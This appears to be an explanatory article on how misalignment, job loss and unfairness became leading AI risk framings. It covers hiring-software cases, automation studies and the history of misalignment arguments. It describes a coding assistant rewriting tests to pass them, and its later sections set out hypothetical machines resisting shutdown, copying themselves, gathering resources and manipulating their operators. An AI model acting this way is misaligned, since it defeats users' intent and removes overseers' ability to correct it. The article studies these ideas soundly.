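# Misalignment, job loss and unfairness: how they became leading AI risks, and whether they still are

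## What the three concerns are and how to tell whether they dominate

People who discuss the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often sum them up in three worries. AI systems may pursue goals that nobody intended, put people out of work, or treat some groups of people worse than others. Whether these are the main ways people present AI risk depends on which other concerns they are compared with and on what "main" means.

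### The three concerns

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. For example, a programmer asks a coding assistant to make a failing program pass its tests, and the assistant rewrites the tests instead of fixing the program. The usual explanation is that developers cannot write down everything they want, so they train the system by rewarding something they can measure, and it learns to produce that. Rewriting the tests only wastes the programmer's time, but a far more capable system that acts on its own could harm people who never used it. The most extreme concern is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The remedies are mostly technical, such as better training and testing before release, though some people also want limits on building systems that nobody can reliably control.

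Technological unemployment is loss of work because machines take over tasks faster than people find new ones. For example, a translation agency might stop paying a translator by the page and pay her a lower rate to correct a machine's drafts, until it no longer needs her at all. The harm falls on workers, and it comes from software that works as its maker promised and from the employers who buy it. Speed matters because a translator who soon finds equally good work adds to unemployment only briefly. Remedies therefore aim to give workers time to adjust or to spread the gains, through retraining, income support and taxes on the profits of automation.

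Fairness is the concern that AI systems treat people worse because of race, sex or another group membership. A mild example is a phone assistant that understands one accent but often mishears another. The cause is usually the data a system learned from, or a choice its designers made without thinking of everyone who would use it. People who focus on this concern ask for audits that compare outcomes between groups, for a right to appeal, and sometimes for an organization to stop using the system.

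### What a framing is

Each of the three concerns is a framing, a way of presenting AI risk in terms of a problem, who suffers from it, its cause and what should be done. The idea comes from communication research. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...", meaning easier to notice and remember. According to Entman, frames define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgment and suggest a remedy, though a given text may do only some of these.

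Entman's best illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programs for fighting it. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. The certain program was chosen by 72%. When Kahneman and Tversky instead described the same programs by how many people would die, so that the certain one meant 400 deaths, only 22% chose it.

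No fact changed between the two versions. Much disagreement about AI is similar, in that two speakers can describe the same event accurately but leave out different parts of it. Speakers can also combine framings, so one article can count toward several. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people talk about AI in the news and on Twitter, separates topics such as bias and existential risk, but it also describes how a critic might link computer chips to fears of uncontrolled AI or environmental damage.

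### One hiring tool, three problems

Many employers now use AI software to sort job applications. When this is described as a fairness problem, the focus is on the applicants. One applicant alleges that software from Workday, an American company, blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). More than 15,000 people have joined the age claims in the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), and the plaintiffs want to add nationwide claims over race, sex and disability. In November 2026 Workday asked the court to stop them from suing as a group. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says each customer switches on and configures the features. People can therefore agree that fairness is the issue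 but disagree about the cause.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested how fourteen large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, screen job applicants. They used about 6,000 real job postings and pairs of applications that differed only in the name, which was typical of either Black or White Americans. The one model from 2023 advanced applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. Every later model showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favor of applicants with Black-sounding names. Gao and colleagues consider a gap in either direction a failure of equal treatment. Because the models judged invented candidates from a short standard instruction, the results don't show how Workday's products treated real ones.

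Job loss is the main concern for recruiters, and the evidence that troubles them is good news for almost everyone else. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then evaluated the interviews and made the hiring decisions. Applicants who spoke to the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer and were also more likely to stay in the job, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Jabarian works. Staffing firms already face tools that screen and shortlist applicants in seconds, and some are moving into recruiting for scarce, specialized AI roles to stay relevant, as Stanciuc (2026) described in *Recruiters chase specialised AI roles as their own jobs come under threat*. But the experiment automated only the interview, so it does not show that the whole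 occupation will disappear.

One can test for misalignment by comparing what the employer wanted with what the software rewards. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had eleven language models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine models score them. The scores depended partly on which model had written the letter, because the scoring models rewarded particular features of style. Several also gave higher marks to their own letters. In the worst pairing, about two in twenty-five strong candidates lost out only because of the model they had used. The effect is modest, and the largest average advantage fell by almost three-quarters when the scoring models also saw the candidate's CV. Even so, software like this would select applicants partly by their choice of chatbot, which employers did not ask for.

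Pagan and colleagues present the finding as a question of fairness, because applicants without a paid subscription may have to use a weaker model. Their numbers support both readings.

An older case involves all three concerns. Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) describes software that a team at Amazon began building in 2014 to automate the search for talent. The software scored applicants from one to five stars, using patterns in ten years of CVs, most of them from men. Goodman explains in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that the tool favored résumés like the earlier ones, so it marked down any that contained the word "women's". It also returned results almost at random, according to Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), and Amazon shut the project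 down.

If Amazon had kept its hiring tool and forced equal scores for men and women, the tool would have been fairer but still unable to find good engineers. If the engineers had instead made the tool an excellent judge of talent, Amazon would have needed fewer recruiters. The framing a company or government adopts matters because a remedy that suits one framing can leave the other problems untouched or make them worse.

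### The rivals, and a list to check against

Hiring software also holds personal data and runs in data centers, and a fraudster might use a similar model to apply under a false name. At least six other categories compete with the three concerns for attention:

- Misuse is deliberate use of AI by people to cause harm, for example in cyberattacks, weapons or fraud. The harmful intention is a person's, whereas in misalignment the unwanted goal is the system's.
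- Misinformation covers false or misleading content that AI systems produce or spread, often without anyone meaning to deceive.
- Privacy risks arise when a system leaks personal information or works it out from other data.
- Overreliance means trusting or depending on AI too much, as when someone follows a chatbot's bad medical advice.
- Power concentration means AI giving a few companies, states or people far more economic or political control than others.
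- Environmental harm comes from the energy that data centers consume and from the making of their hardware.

The most useful reference list is the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT)'s *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which sorts entries from existing lists of AI risks into a common scheme. The database now holds 1,725 entries from 74 documents. *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, describes the scheme's seven domains and 24 risks.

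| Domain | Risks | Where the three concerns sit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups | Fairness: discrimination and unequal performance |
| 2. Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks on AI systems | |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of a shared reality | |
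| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy | |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits; increased inequality and decline in employment quality; economic and cultural devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | Technological unemployment: inequality and employment quality |
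| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency or interpretability; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | Misalignment: AI pursuing its own goals |

"Competitive dynamics" refers to companies or states racing one another and releasing unsafe systems as a result. "AI welfare" concerns the treatment of AI systems that might be able to feel, and "multi-agent risks" come from AI systems interacting with each other.

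The three concerns take up four of the 24 entries but don't match them exactly. Unemployment shares an entry with inequality and bad working conditions. The entry on dangerous capabilities covers mass harm from malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failure, so a person who puts it first may be worried about hackers or about the AI itself. Some terms are also ambiguous. As Slattery and colleagues point out, "privacy" can mean that a model leaks its training data or that a government watches its citizens. The entries also don't show which risks matter most, because the repository does not record how likely or how severe each risk is.

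### Five meanings of "dominant"

Entman defined the dominant meaning of a text as the interpretation most people are likely to notice, take in and accept. Nobody can observe that directly for a subject as broad as AI. People who say one framing dominates usually mean one of five things that are easier to measure.

A framing may be the most researched, with the largest share of papers or funding. That share depends on how the fields are defined. AI safety is the research community concerned mainly with misalignment, misuse and catastrophic harm from highly capable systems. AI ethics is the community concerned mainly with fairness, accountability, privacy and other harms of systems in use. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes how the two compete for attention and money. Part of the rivalry is over the distraction argument, the claim that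 attention to existential risk takes attention away from harms AI already causes. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) makes a version of this argument and calls the definitions behind a count of safety and ethics papers the count's "main design decision". Different definitions can produce very different counts. For example, *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should include any work meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would make every paper on biased hiring software a safety paper.

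Another measure is legislation, where a concern has an advantage if existing laws already apply to it. The age claims against Workday, for example, rest on the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which Congress passed in 1967. A legislature that wants to prevent misalignment has less existing law to build on. Governments may respond to job loss with unemployment benefits or training schemes that never mention AI, so a count of AI laws would miss them. The count also depends on whether it includes every bill introduced or only those that pass.

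News coverage favors events such as lawsuits and layoffs over slow changes such as a shift in who controls computing power, because an event gives reporters something to write about on a given day. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* compares outlets in six countries because national and political differences may shape which risks the media put on the agenda. But heavy coverage does not necessarily persuade readers. Entman warned that a frame's presence in a text does not guarantee its influence on readers, who bring their own beliefs to it.

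The framing of poll questions can affect measurements of public fear. Entman cites surveys on AIDS in which a majority supported patients' rights when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Similarly, people may answer a poll question about AI differently if it mentions "your job" rather than "humanity". If they have to choose from a list, they cannot name a worry that the pollster left out.

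Finally, experts can rank risks by how bad they could be. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged the severity of all 24 risks up to 2030. This way of ranking favors rare disasters. A 1% chance of a million deaths equals 10,000 deaths on average, so an expert who reasons this way may rank it near the top before there are any victims, lawsuits or data to study. The ranking also depends on the period chosen, because a danger that seems remote over five years may rank first over fifty.

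A framing can therefore lead on one measure and trail on another even if every count is correct. The claim that the three concerns dominate can be read strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, misalignment, job loss and unfairness must take the top three places, ahead of misuse, power concentration and everything else in the MIT list. On the loose reading, they only need to make up most of the total between them. If misalignment came first on some measure and job loss tenth, the strict claim would be false on that measure, but the loose one could still be true if misalignment's share were large enough.

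## Fear of machines taking jobs, 1930 to 2019

Job loss is the oldest of the three concerns. People worried about machines replacing workers in the nineteenth century, but the term "technological unemployment" became well known through *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), an essay by the British economist John Maynard Keynes. Keynes first gave it as a talk in 1928, then expanded it and published it in October 1930, during a slump.

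### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

Keynes described technological unemployment as a "new disease" whose name some of his readers might not yet have heard. He blamed it on people finding ways to save labor faster than they found new uses for it. He noted that output per head in American factories was 40% higher in 1925 than in 1919, and he thought that farms, mines and factories might need only a quarter of the usual human effort within his own lifetime.

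Keynes was not very worried about this unemployment, which he called "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". In the long run, he thought, the same inventions would make everyone richer. He predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher after a hundred years. By then people would have satisfied their basic needs and would prefer free time to more goods, although most would still want some work to do. He suggested sharing out the remaining work through a fifteen-hour week. He mainly feared that people would not know what to do with themselves.

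The fifteen-hour week that Keynes predicted hasn't arrived. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off took most of the productivity gains after that. Keynes had assumed that the gains would be widely shared, and much of the later argument about automation concerns that assumption.

### The automation debate of the 1960s

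The next big scare followed a recession. American unemployment rose from 5.0% in June 1959 to 7.1% in May 1961, and many people blamed computers and automatic machinery. "The Automation Jobless", a February 1961 *Time* article quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014), reported that new industries employed fewer people than the old ones had, and that machines were starting to take over the office jobs that had made up for losses in factories. That May, in the speech proposing a moon landing, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress for a program to train or retrain several hundred thousand workers.

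By the mid-1960s the press and public were in what McGee's *Confronting Automation* calls an "automation panic". The most radical statement of the fear came in March 1964, when the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson. Its 26 signers included the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the chemist Linus Pauling. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the committee's word for the combination of computers and self-regulating machines.

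The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution argued that most people can buy things only because they have jobs. When machines replace workers, those workers have less to spend, so companies sell less and need even fewer people. The committee doubted that ordinary policies could break this cycle. It estimated that national output had to grow by $30 billion a year just to keep unemployment from rising, and by another $40 billion to $60 billion to bring unemployment down to an acceptable level. It expected private industry to create no significant number of jobs in the coming years if computers spread through services too.

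They wanted more automation, and an adequate income for every family as a right, whether or not anyone in it had a job. For the transition, they proposed public works, cheap housing and training 100,000 extra teachers a year. They also thought that automation was hitting Black Americans hardest, so worries about jobs and about unequal treatment already overlapped.

Congress responded to the general alarm by creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964. By then the economy was booming, and a reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote that the Commission's purpose was "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". Its members included the economist Robert Solow, the car workers' leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company made them.

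In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the Commission rejected the view that machines were about to make paid work obsolete. It reasoned that if output per hour rises by 2% in a year and the labor force grows by 1%, the economy has to produce about 3% more to keep unemployment steady, or slightly less if working hours shorten. American output had grown by 5.2% a year between 1947 and 1953 but by only 2.4% a year between 1953 and 1960. The Commission calculated that an extra 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have kept unemployment from rising in those later years, and it attributed the shortfall to weak demand for goods and services.

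Both groups agreed that productivity was rising unusually fast and that machines were putting particular people out of work. They disagreed about whether the government could raise demand enough to employ those people elsewhere. Events soon supported the Commission, which thought it could. Congress cut taxes in 1964, employment grew by 1.8 million between 1964 and 1965, and unemployment was down to 3.8% in February 1966, when the Commission published its findings. The signers of the memorandum could have replied that spending on the Vietnam War was helping, since they had named military budgets as one of the few things supporting employment. But they had also called it impossible to raise demand fast enough, and it had happened while computers continued to spread.

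The Commission summed up its view in the sentence "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It still recognized that displacement did harm. Employment in coal mining had fallen by 46% in seven years, and whole towns had lost their main employer. Assuming 3% unemployment, the Commission projected 88.7 million jobs in 1975, 18.3 million more than in 1964. It warned that if nonwhite workers kept the same share of each occupation, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the overall rate. It therefore recommended that the government act as employer of last resort and guarantee families a minimum income, which was close to the memorandum's proposals. Reuther and four other members still complained that the Commission's report lacked urgency.

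Unemployment did not climb steadily over the following decades, as Conversable Economist points out, although industries kept shrinking in some places and growing in others, and employers kept asking for more skill. The worry faded enough that a later National Academies panel considered rapid adoption of new technology essential for American jobs and wages in the 1980s and 1990s, because the country had become more exposed to foreign trade.

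### How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47%

The fear returned in 2013, when Frey and Osborne, two researchers at Oxford, estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of "computerisation". Earlier economists had assumed that computers could replace people only in routine tasks, which follow explicit rules. Frey and Osborne thought that machine learning had removed that limit, because a program can learn from examples how to do a task that nobody knows how to write rules for. They could not measure the effects of technology that employers had barely begun to use, so they relied on expert judgment and extended it with a statistical model.

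They began with O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what people do in each occupation and which abilities they need. After matching it to employment figures, they had 702 occupations covering about 138 million jobs.

They then worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 of these occupations by hand, choosing only the ones they felt most confident about. They read each occupation's description and labeled it 1 if they judged that computer-controlled equipment of the day could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not.

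Frey and Osborne chose nine O\*NET ratings for the model to generalize from, all measuring things machines were bad at. Three concern physical work: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often people work in cramped spaces. A low rating for manual dexterity corresponds to screwing in a light bulb, and a high one to performing open-heart surgery. Two more ratings, originality and knowledge of the fine arts, stand for creativity. The other four are social and cover perceiving how others react, negotiating, persuading, and caring for people.

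Frey and Osborne then used a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases from labeled examples, to relate the nine ratings to the 70 labels. For each occupation, the classifier computed a number *f* from the ratings and turned it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)). An *f* of zero gives a probability of one half, and larger values bring it closer to one. To check the classifier, they trained it on a random half of the labeled occupations and tested it on the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different splits. It scored 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

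The classifier could reproduce the researchers' opinions about occupations it had not seen, which shows that the opinions were at least consistent. That result does not establish that they were right, because nobody yet knew which occupations machines would take over.

Finally, the classifier scored all 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne defined a probability above 0.7 as high risk and one below 0.3 as low risk. The high-risk group made up 47% of employment, the medium group 19% and the low group 33%. About 65 million jobs were at high risk. Cashiers, telemarketers and paralegals were in the high-risk group, while lawyers, most managers and most teachers and health workers were at low risk.

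### What the number meant and how people reported it

Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They scored jobs on what machines could technically do, and left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance. They also considered only jobs that existed in 2010, so new occupations are missing. The 47% is therefore not a forecast of unemployment, which depends on whether displaced people find other work.

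They gave no firm date either, writing that the high-risk occupations could be automated "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". But they also said these jobs could be automated "relatively soon" and treated the probabilities as a rough timeline, so some readers understandably inferred a deadline.

Many readers took the study as a forecast. Reason's *Good News* described nearly half of American jobs as at risk of being "automated away during the next two decades". Even economists who criticized the study restated it as a claim about the next 10 to 20 years. Others applied the American scores to the workforces of other countries and estimated that about 35% of jobs in Finland and 59% in Germany were at risk. White House reports on AI discussed job automation in 2016.

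The assumptions about which tasks are hard to automate are out of date. Frey and Osborne thought machines would probably remain unable to do creative and social tasks for a decade or two, and noted that chatbots still failed to convince judges they were human. AI agents now conduct job interviews, as in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment.

### Why other researchers got 9%

*The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), a study of mostly rich countries by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, kept much of Frey and Osborne's approach but estimated the risk for individual jobs instead of whole occupations. Frey and Osborne had given everyone in an occupation the same chance of automation, which assumed that all bookkeepers, for example, did the same tasks. They put that chance at 98% for bookkeeping and accounting clerks, but in an American survey only 24% of these clerks could do their work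 without group work or face-to-face contact. Only 4% of retail salespeople could, although Frey and Osborne had given their occupation a 92% chance of automation.

Arntz and her co-authors used an international survey in which workers reported their tasks. They matched each American in it to the Frey and Osborne scores for that person's occupation, and estimated how the scores varied with those tasks and with characteristics such as education and income. They used this relationship to predict a separate score for each worker. Only 9% of Americans scored 70% or more. The average for 21 countries was also 9%, with a range from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria.

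An invented economy of 50 clerks and 50 nurses shows how the two methods can produce such different results. Suppose that a job's risk score is the share of the working week that a machine could handle, and that any score above 70% is high risk.

| Workers | Number | Share of the week a machine could handle | High risk if one scores occupations? | High risk if one scores each job? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
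| Clerks who mainly enter invoices | 10 | 95% | Yes | Yes |
| Clerks who also deal with clients | 40 | 65% | Yes | No |
| Nurses | 50 | 20% | No | No |
| **Workers at high risk** | | | **50** | **10** |

The average clerk has a score of 71%, so the first method puts all 50 clerks at high risk. The second method counts only the ten who mainly enter invoices. The results differ because the first method applies the cut-off to an average, not because either method is wrong about what machines can do. The difference can also run the other way. If the machine could handle only 60% of the week for the clerks who deal with clients, the average score would fall to 67%. The first method would then count nobody, while the second would still count ten.

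Looking at individual jobs instead of whole occupations explains most of the difference between 47% and 9%, but not all of it. *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017) found that, with everything else held equal, this change lowered the figure from 38% to 9%. The remaining nine points, from 47% to 38%, come from other differences between the studies. Das Progressive Zentrum's *No need for automation angst but automation policies* attributes the fall to 9% partly to workers specializing in niches within their occupation that are hard to automate. Some of the fall may be a by-product of the method, because predictions from a model like this bunch closer to the average than the scores they are based on, which leaves fewer people above 70%.

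Expert judgment affects these estimates at least as much as the choice between scoring occupations and scoring tasks. ITIF's *Unfortunately, Technology Will Not Eliminate Many Jobs* (2017) scored whole occupations, as Frey and Osborne had, but went through the official list of American occupations by hand and put at most 8% of jobs at high risk. A later OECD study of tasks found 14% of jobs highly vulnerable across 32 countries and another 32% somewhat less vulnerable, according to a press report that the Center for Jobs reposted. Estimates for the United States alone run from 8% to 47%, and nobody could check them against real outcomes when they appeared.

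The lower figures are not forecasts of job loss either. Arntz and her co-authors listed reasons why actual losses might be even smaller: companies adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and cheaper products can increase sales and therefore hiring. In a German survey, only 4% of firms had started or were about to start projects under the government's plan for digital industry.

But a low figure can also understate job losses. In the invented economy, a machine could do as much work as 35 full-time clerks. If an employer regrouped the remaining tasks, 15 clerks could do them, even though only ten clerks have high-risk jobs. What happens to the other 25 depends on how much new business the savings bring in and whether there is new work for them.

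### Tasks lost and tasks gained

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) models production as a set of tasks that companies can assign to workers or to capital, meaning machines and software. Automation moves tasks from workers to capital. This "displacement effect" always reduces labor's share of the value that companies produce, but automation also raises productivity, which can increase demand for workers in the remaining tasks. Total demand for labor can therefore rise or fall.

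New tasks have the opposite effect. When a technology creates work that people do better than machines, labor's share of income and the demand for workers both rise. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect.

Suppose a company produces $10 million of value a year and pays 60% of it, or $6 million, in wages. It buys software that takes over some of the tasks, and the workers' share falls to 50%. Lower costs attract customers and the value it produces grows to $11 million, but total wages still fall to $5.5 million. At that share, the company would have to produce $12 million to pay $6 million in wages again. If it also develops a new service that needs people, and the workers' share recovers to 56% of the $11 million, it pays about $6.2 million in wages, though not necessarily to the workers who lost their tasks.

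In this model, the most damaging automation replaces people but saves little, so it brings little growth to make up for the displacement. The model also explains why the optimists of the 1960s could be right. For decades, new tasks and growing output had made up for the workers machines displaced, but nothing in the model guarantees that they always will.

Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the balance had worsened in the United States. They attributed slower employment growth over the previous three decades to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), slower creation of new tasks, and slower productivity growth. Their evidence is indirect, since they inferred the movement of tasks from industry-level data. Still, it gave economists a reason for concern that did not depend on guesses about what future machines could do.

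By 2019 most economists expected machines to take over parts of jobs more often than whole ones, and none of the main studies predicted mass unemployment. They worried more about who would lose out. Frey and Osborne and their critics had all found that people with low pay and little education faced the highest risk, so economists usually recommended retraining and better schooling. They were less sure whether new tasks would appear quickly enough for the people who needed them. Keynes had described the same race between saving labor and finding uses for it in 1930.

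## Misalignment from early warnings to a research field, 1951 to 2016

The economists and committees that argued about automation mostly assumed that machines would do what their owners wanted. A few mathematicians were less sure, even when computers could barely play checkers. Their doubts grew into the modern argument about misalignment, though most AI researchers gave it little attention until after 2014.

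### Three early warnings

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, argued in the BBC radio talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In another remark that year, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he imagined keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments".

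Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, was more concerned with the instructions people give machines. He argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) that machines can act too fast for anyone to correct them, so people must check beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they want. He pointed to checkers programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning, and warned that a similar program trained on war games might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points if the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted.

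I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, explained in 1965 how machines might become far more intelligent than people. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) quotes that condition, which many retellings leave out.

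### Why the idea stayed marginal

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, according to quotations on organism.earth. In 1970 he proposed an association to study the consequences, and he hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. But such an association would have had nothing to examine. Wiener had judged that the chess programs of his day played at the level of a fair amateur, and decades later AI systems still did only narrow tasks.

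Burden and colleagues describe nearly everything written before 2000 as speculation, with no formal theory or observations behind it. Much of it was fiction. The timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) credits several of the main ideas to novels, including one from 1977 in which a program fakes its own death to gain power in secret. Members of the Extropians mailing list, which began in 1991, discussed many of the arguments that were made later, but they had agreed to keep the early messages private.

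The subject's best-known advocates probably didn't help its reputation. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge warned in 1993 of "physical extinction of the human race", and the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that progress would become too fast to follow in 2045. The astronomer Martin Rees, who took other threats to humanity seriously, placed both men at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe".

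### The argument in four premises

After 2000 a handful of writers restated these fears using decision theory, the mathematics of choosing between actions with uncertain results. The most important were Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist; Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist; and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford. They divided the argument up in different ways, but it comes down to four premises:

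1. Intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent system could have almost any goal.
2. Most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.
3. A system far more capable than people could get its way even if they opposed it.
4. It is very hard to state exactly what people value.

If all four are true, a highly capable system whose goal is slightly wrong could do enormous damage without malice. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and stops anyone who tries to interfere, because interference would mean fewer paperclips.

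### Could a very intelligent system have a foolish goal?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called the first premise the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A system could use that skill to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on a beach, and being good at planning does not rule out the second goal.

Some philosophers think that moral truths motivate anyone who fully understands them. If they are right, a sufficiently intelligent machine might discover that turning people into paperclips is wrong, and stop. Bostrom replied that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever ability it needs to understand moral truths. Such a machine would be just as powerful, even though these philosophers would not call it fully rational.

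The reply works because it defines intelligence narrowly, which is reasonable here because skill at planning is what would make the machine dangerous. But the thesis only establishes that clever systems with terrible goals are possible. Bostrom noted that it doesn't show how easy it would be to build in any particular goal, so by itself it gives no reason to expect a bad one.

### Resources and the off switch

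Omohundro's main example was a chess robot. In a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he argued that the robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources unless its designers were very careful. It would resist being turned off even if nobody had programmed it to fear death, because a robot that is off wins no games. If staying on means 1,000 more wins, any action that raises its chance of staying on by one percentage point is worth ten wins.

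More computing power also helps with almost any task. So does keeping the same goal, because a chess robot that someone reprograms to play checkers will win fewer chess games. Bostrom called this pattern instrumental convergence. Omohundro used the word "drives" for tendencies that a system acts on "unless something explicitly contradicts them" (*Rational agents have universal drives*, Self-Aware Systems, 2013).

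Bostrom argued that modest goals would not necessarily avoid the problem. In his example, a machine told to make 32 paperclips could never be completely certain that it had made 32 good ones. If extra checking had no downside, it would keep testing them and acquiring resources for more tests, because each test would slightly raise its probability of success.

That answer depends on the machine maximizing expected utility, which means scoring every outcome and choosing the action with the highest average score, weighted by probability. Omohundro thought advanced systems would converge on this way of choosing because other ways waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. Bostrom was less sure, because an agent that never meets anyone ready to exploit such inconsistencies loses little by keeping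 them. Burden and colleagues add that people are generally intelligent without obviously maximizing anything.

A designer could also penalize the machine for using resources, or program it to stop once it calculates a 99% probability that it has finished. Burden and colleagues accept that repeated corrections might eventually make the paperclip task safe, but making paperclips is an unusually simple task.

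Designing a reliable off switch also proved difficult. Burden and colleagues describe work by Nate Soares and others showing that the behavior of a system with a shutdown button depends on the score it gives to being shut down. If the score is too low, the system resists shutdown. If it is too high, the system tries to get people to press the button. If designers make the system indifferent between shutting down and continuing, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever they turn out badly. These problems do not prove that a safe design is impossible, but an off switch was not yet a solution.

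The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made a different objection, which a reader quoted in a 2016 discussion of the argument. He suggested that very intelligent machines would mostly be interested in one another and would leave people alone, much as people leave most ants alone. Bostrom had already given two reasons to doubt this: people might threaten the machine, and their bodies and surroundings are physical resources. He conceded, however, that the reasons for gaining resources become much less clear when a system has rivals of similar power. The premise is therefore most convincing for a single system without such rivals.

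### Could it get its way?

By 1970, Good no longer believed that people could rely on switching a machine off. In a passage quoted by Muehlhauser, he explained that a machine could recommend who should operate it, suggest paying them well, choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Vinge made a similar point about locking a machine away. He wrote that if you were locked up by people who thought a million times more slowly than you, you could eventually come up with "helpful advice" that would also set you free.

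These stories assume a very large gap in ability, and the main dispute of the period was whether one would open. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects an exchange that began on a blog in 2008. Yudkowsky thought one system could improve its own design, use the improvement to find the next one, and leave everyone else behind. Robin Hanson, an American economist, expected progress to come from many small advances spread across many competing projects, so that no single system would get far ahead.

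Who is right depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose a system makes itself 10% more capable in its first round of redesign. If every later round also adds 10%, it will be over a hundred times as capable after fifty rounds. If each gain is only half the size of the previous one, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called these gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and treated their size as an open question.

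The economist Bryan Caplan thought Hanson had won. Caplan (2016) wrote that he would be grateful for self-driving cars within ten years, before his younger son was old enough to drive. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that nobody has good knowledge of such dates. He said that the physicist Enrico Fermi had predicted useful nuclear power was fifty years away, just two years before Fermi oversaw the first reactor. Driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities before Caplan's ten years were up, though that is weak evidence of how fast a machine could redesign itself.

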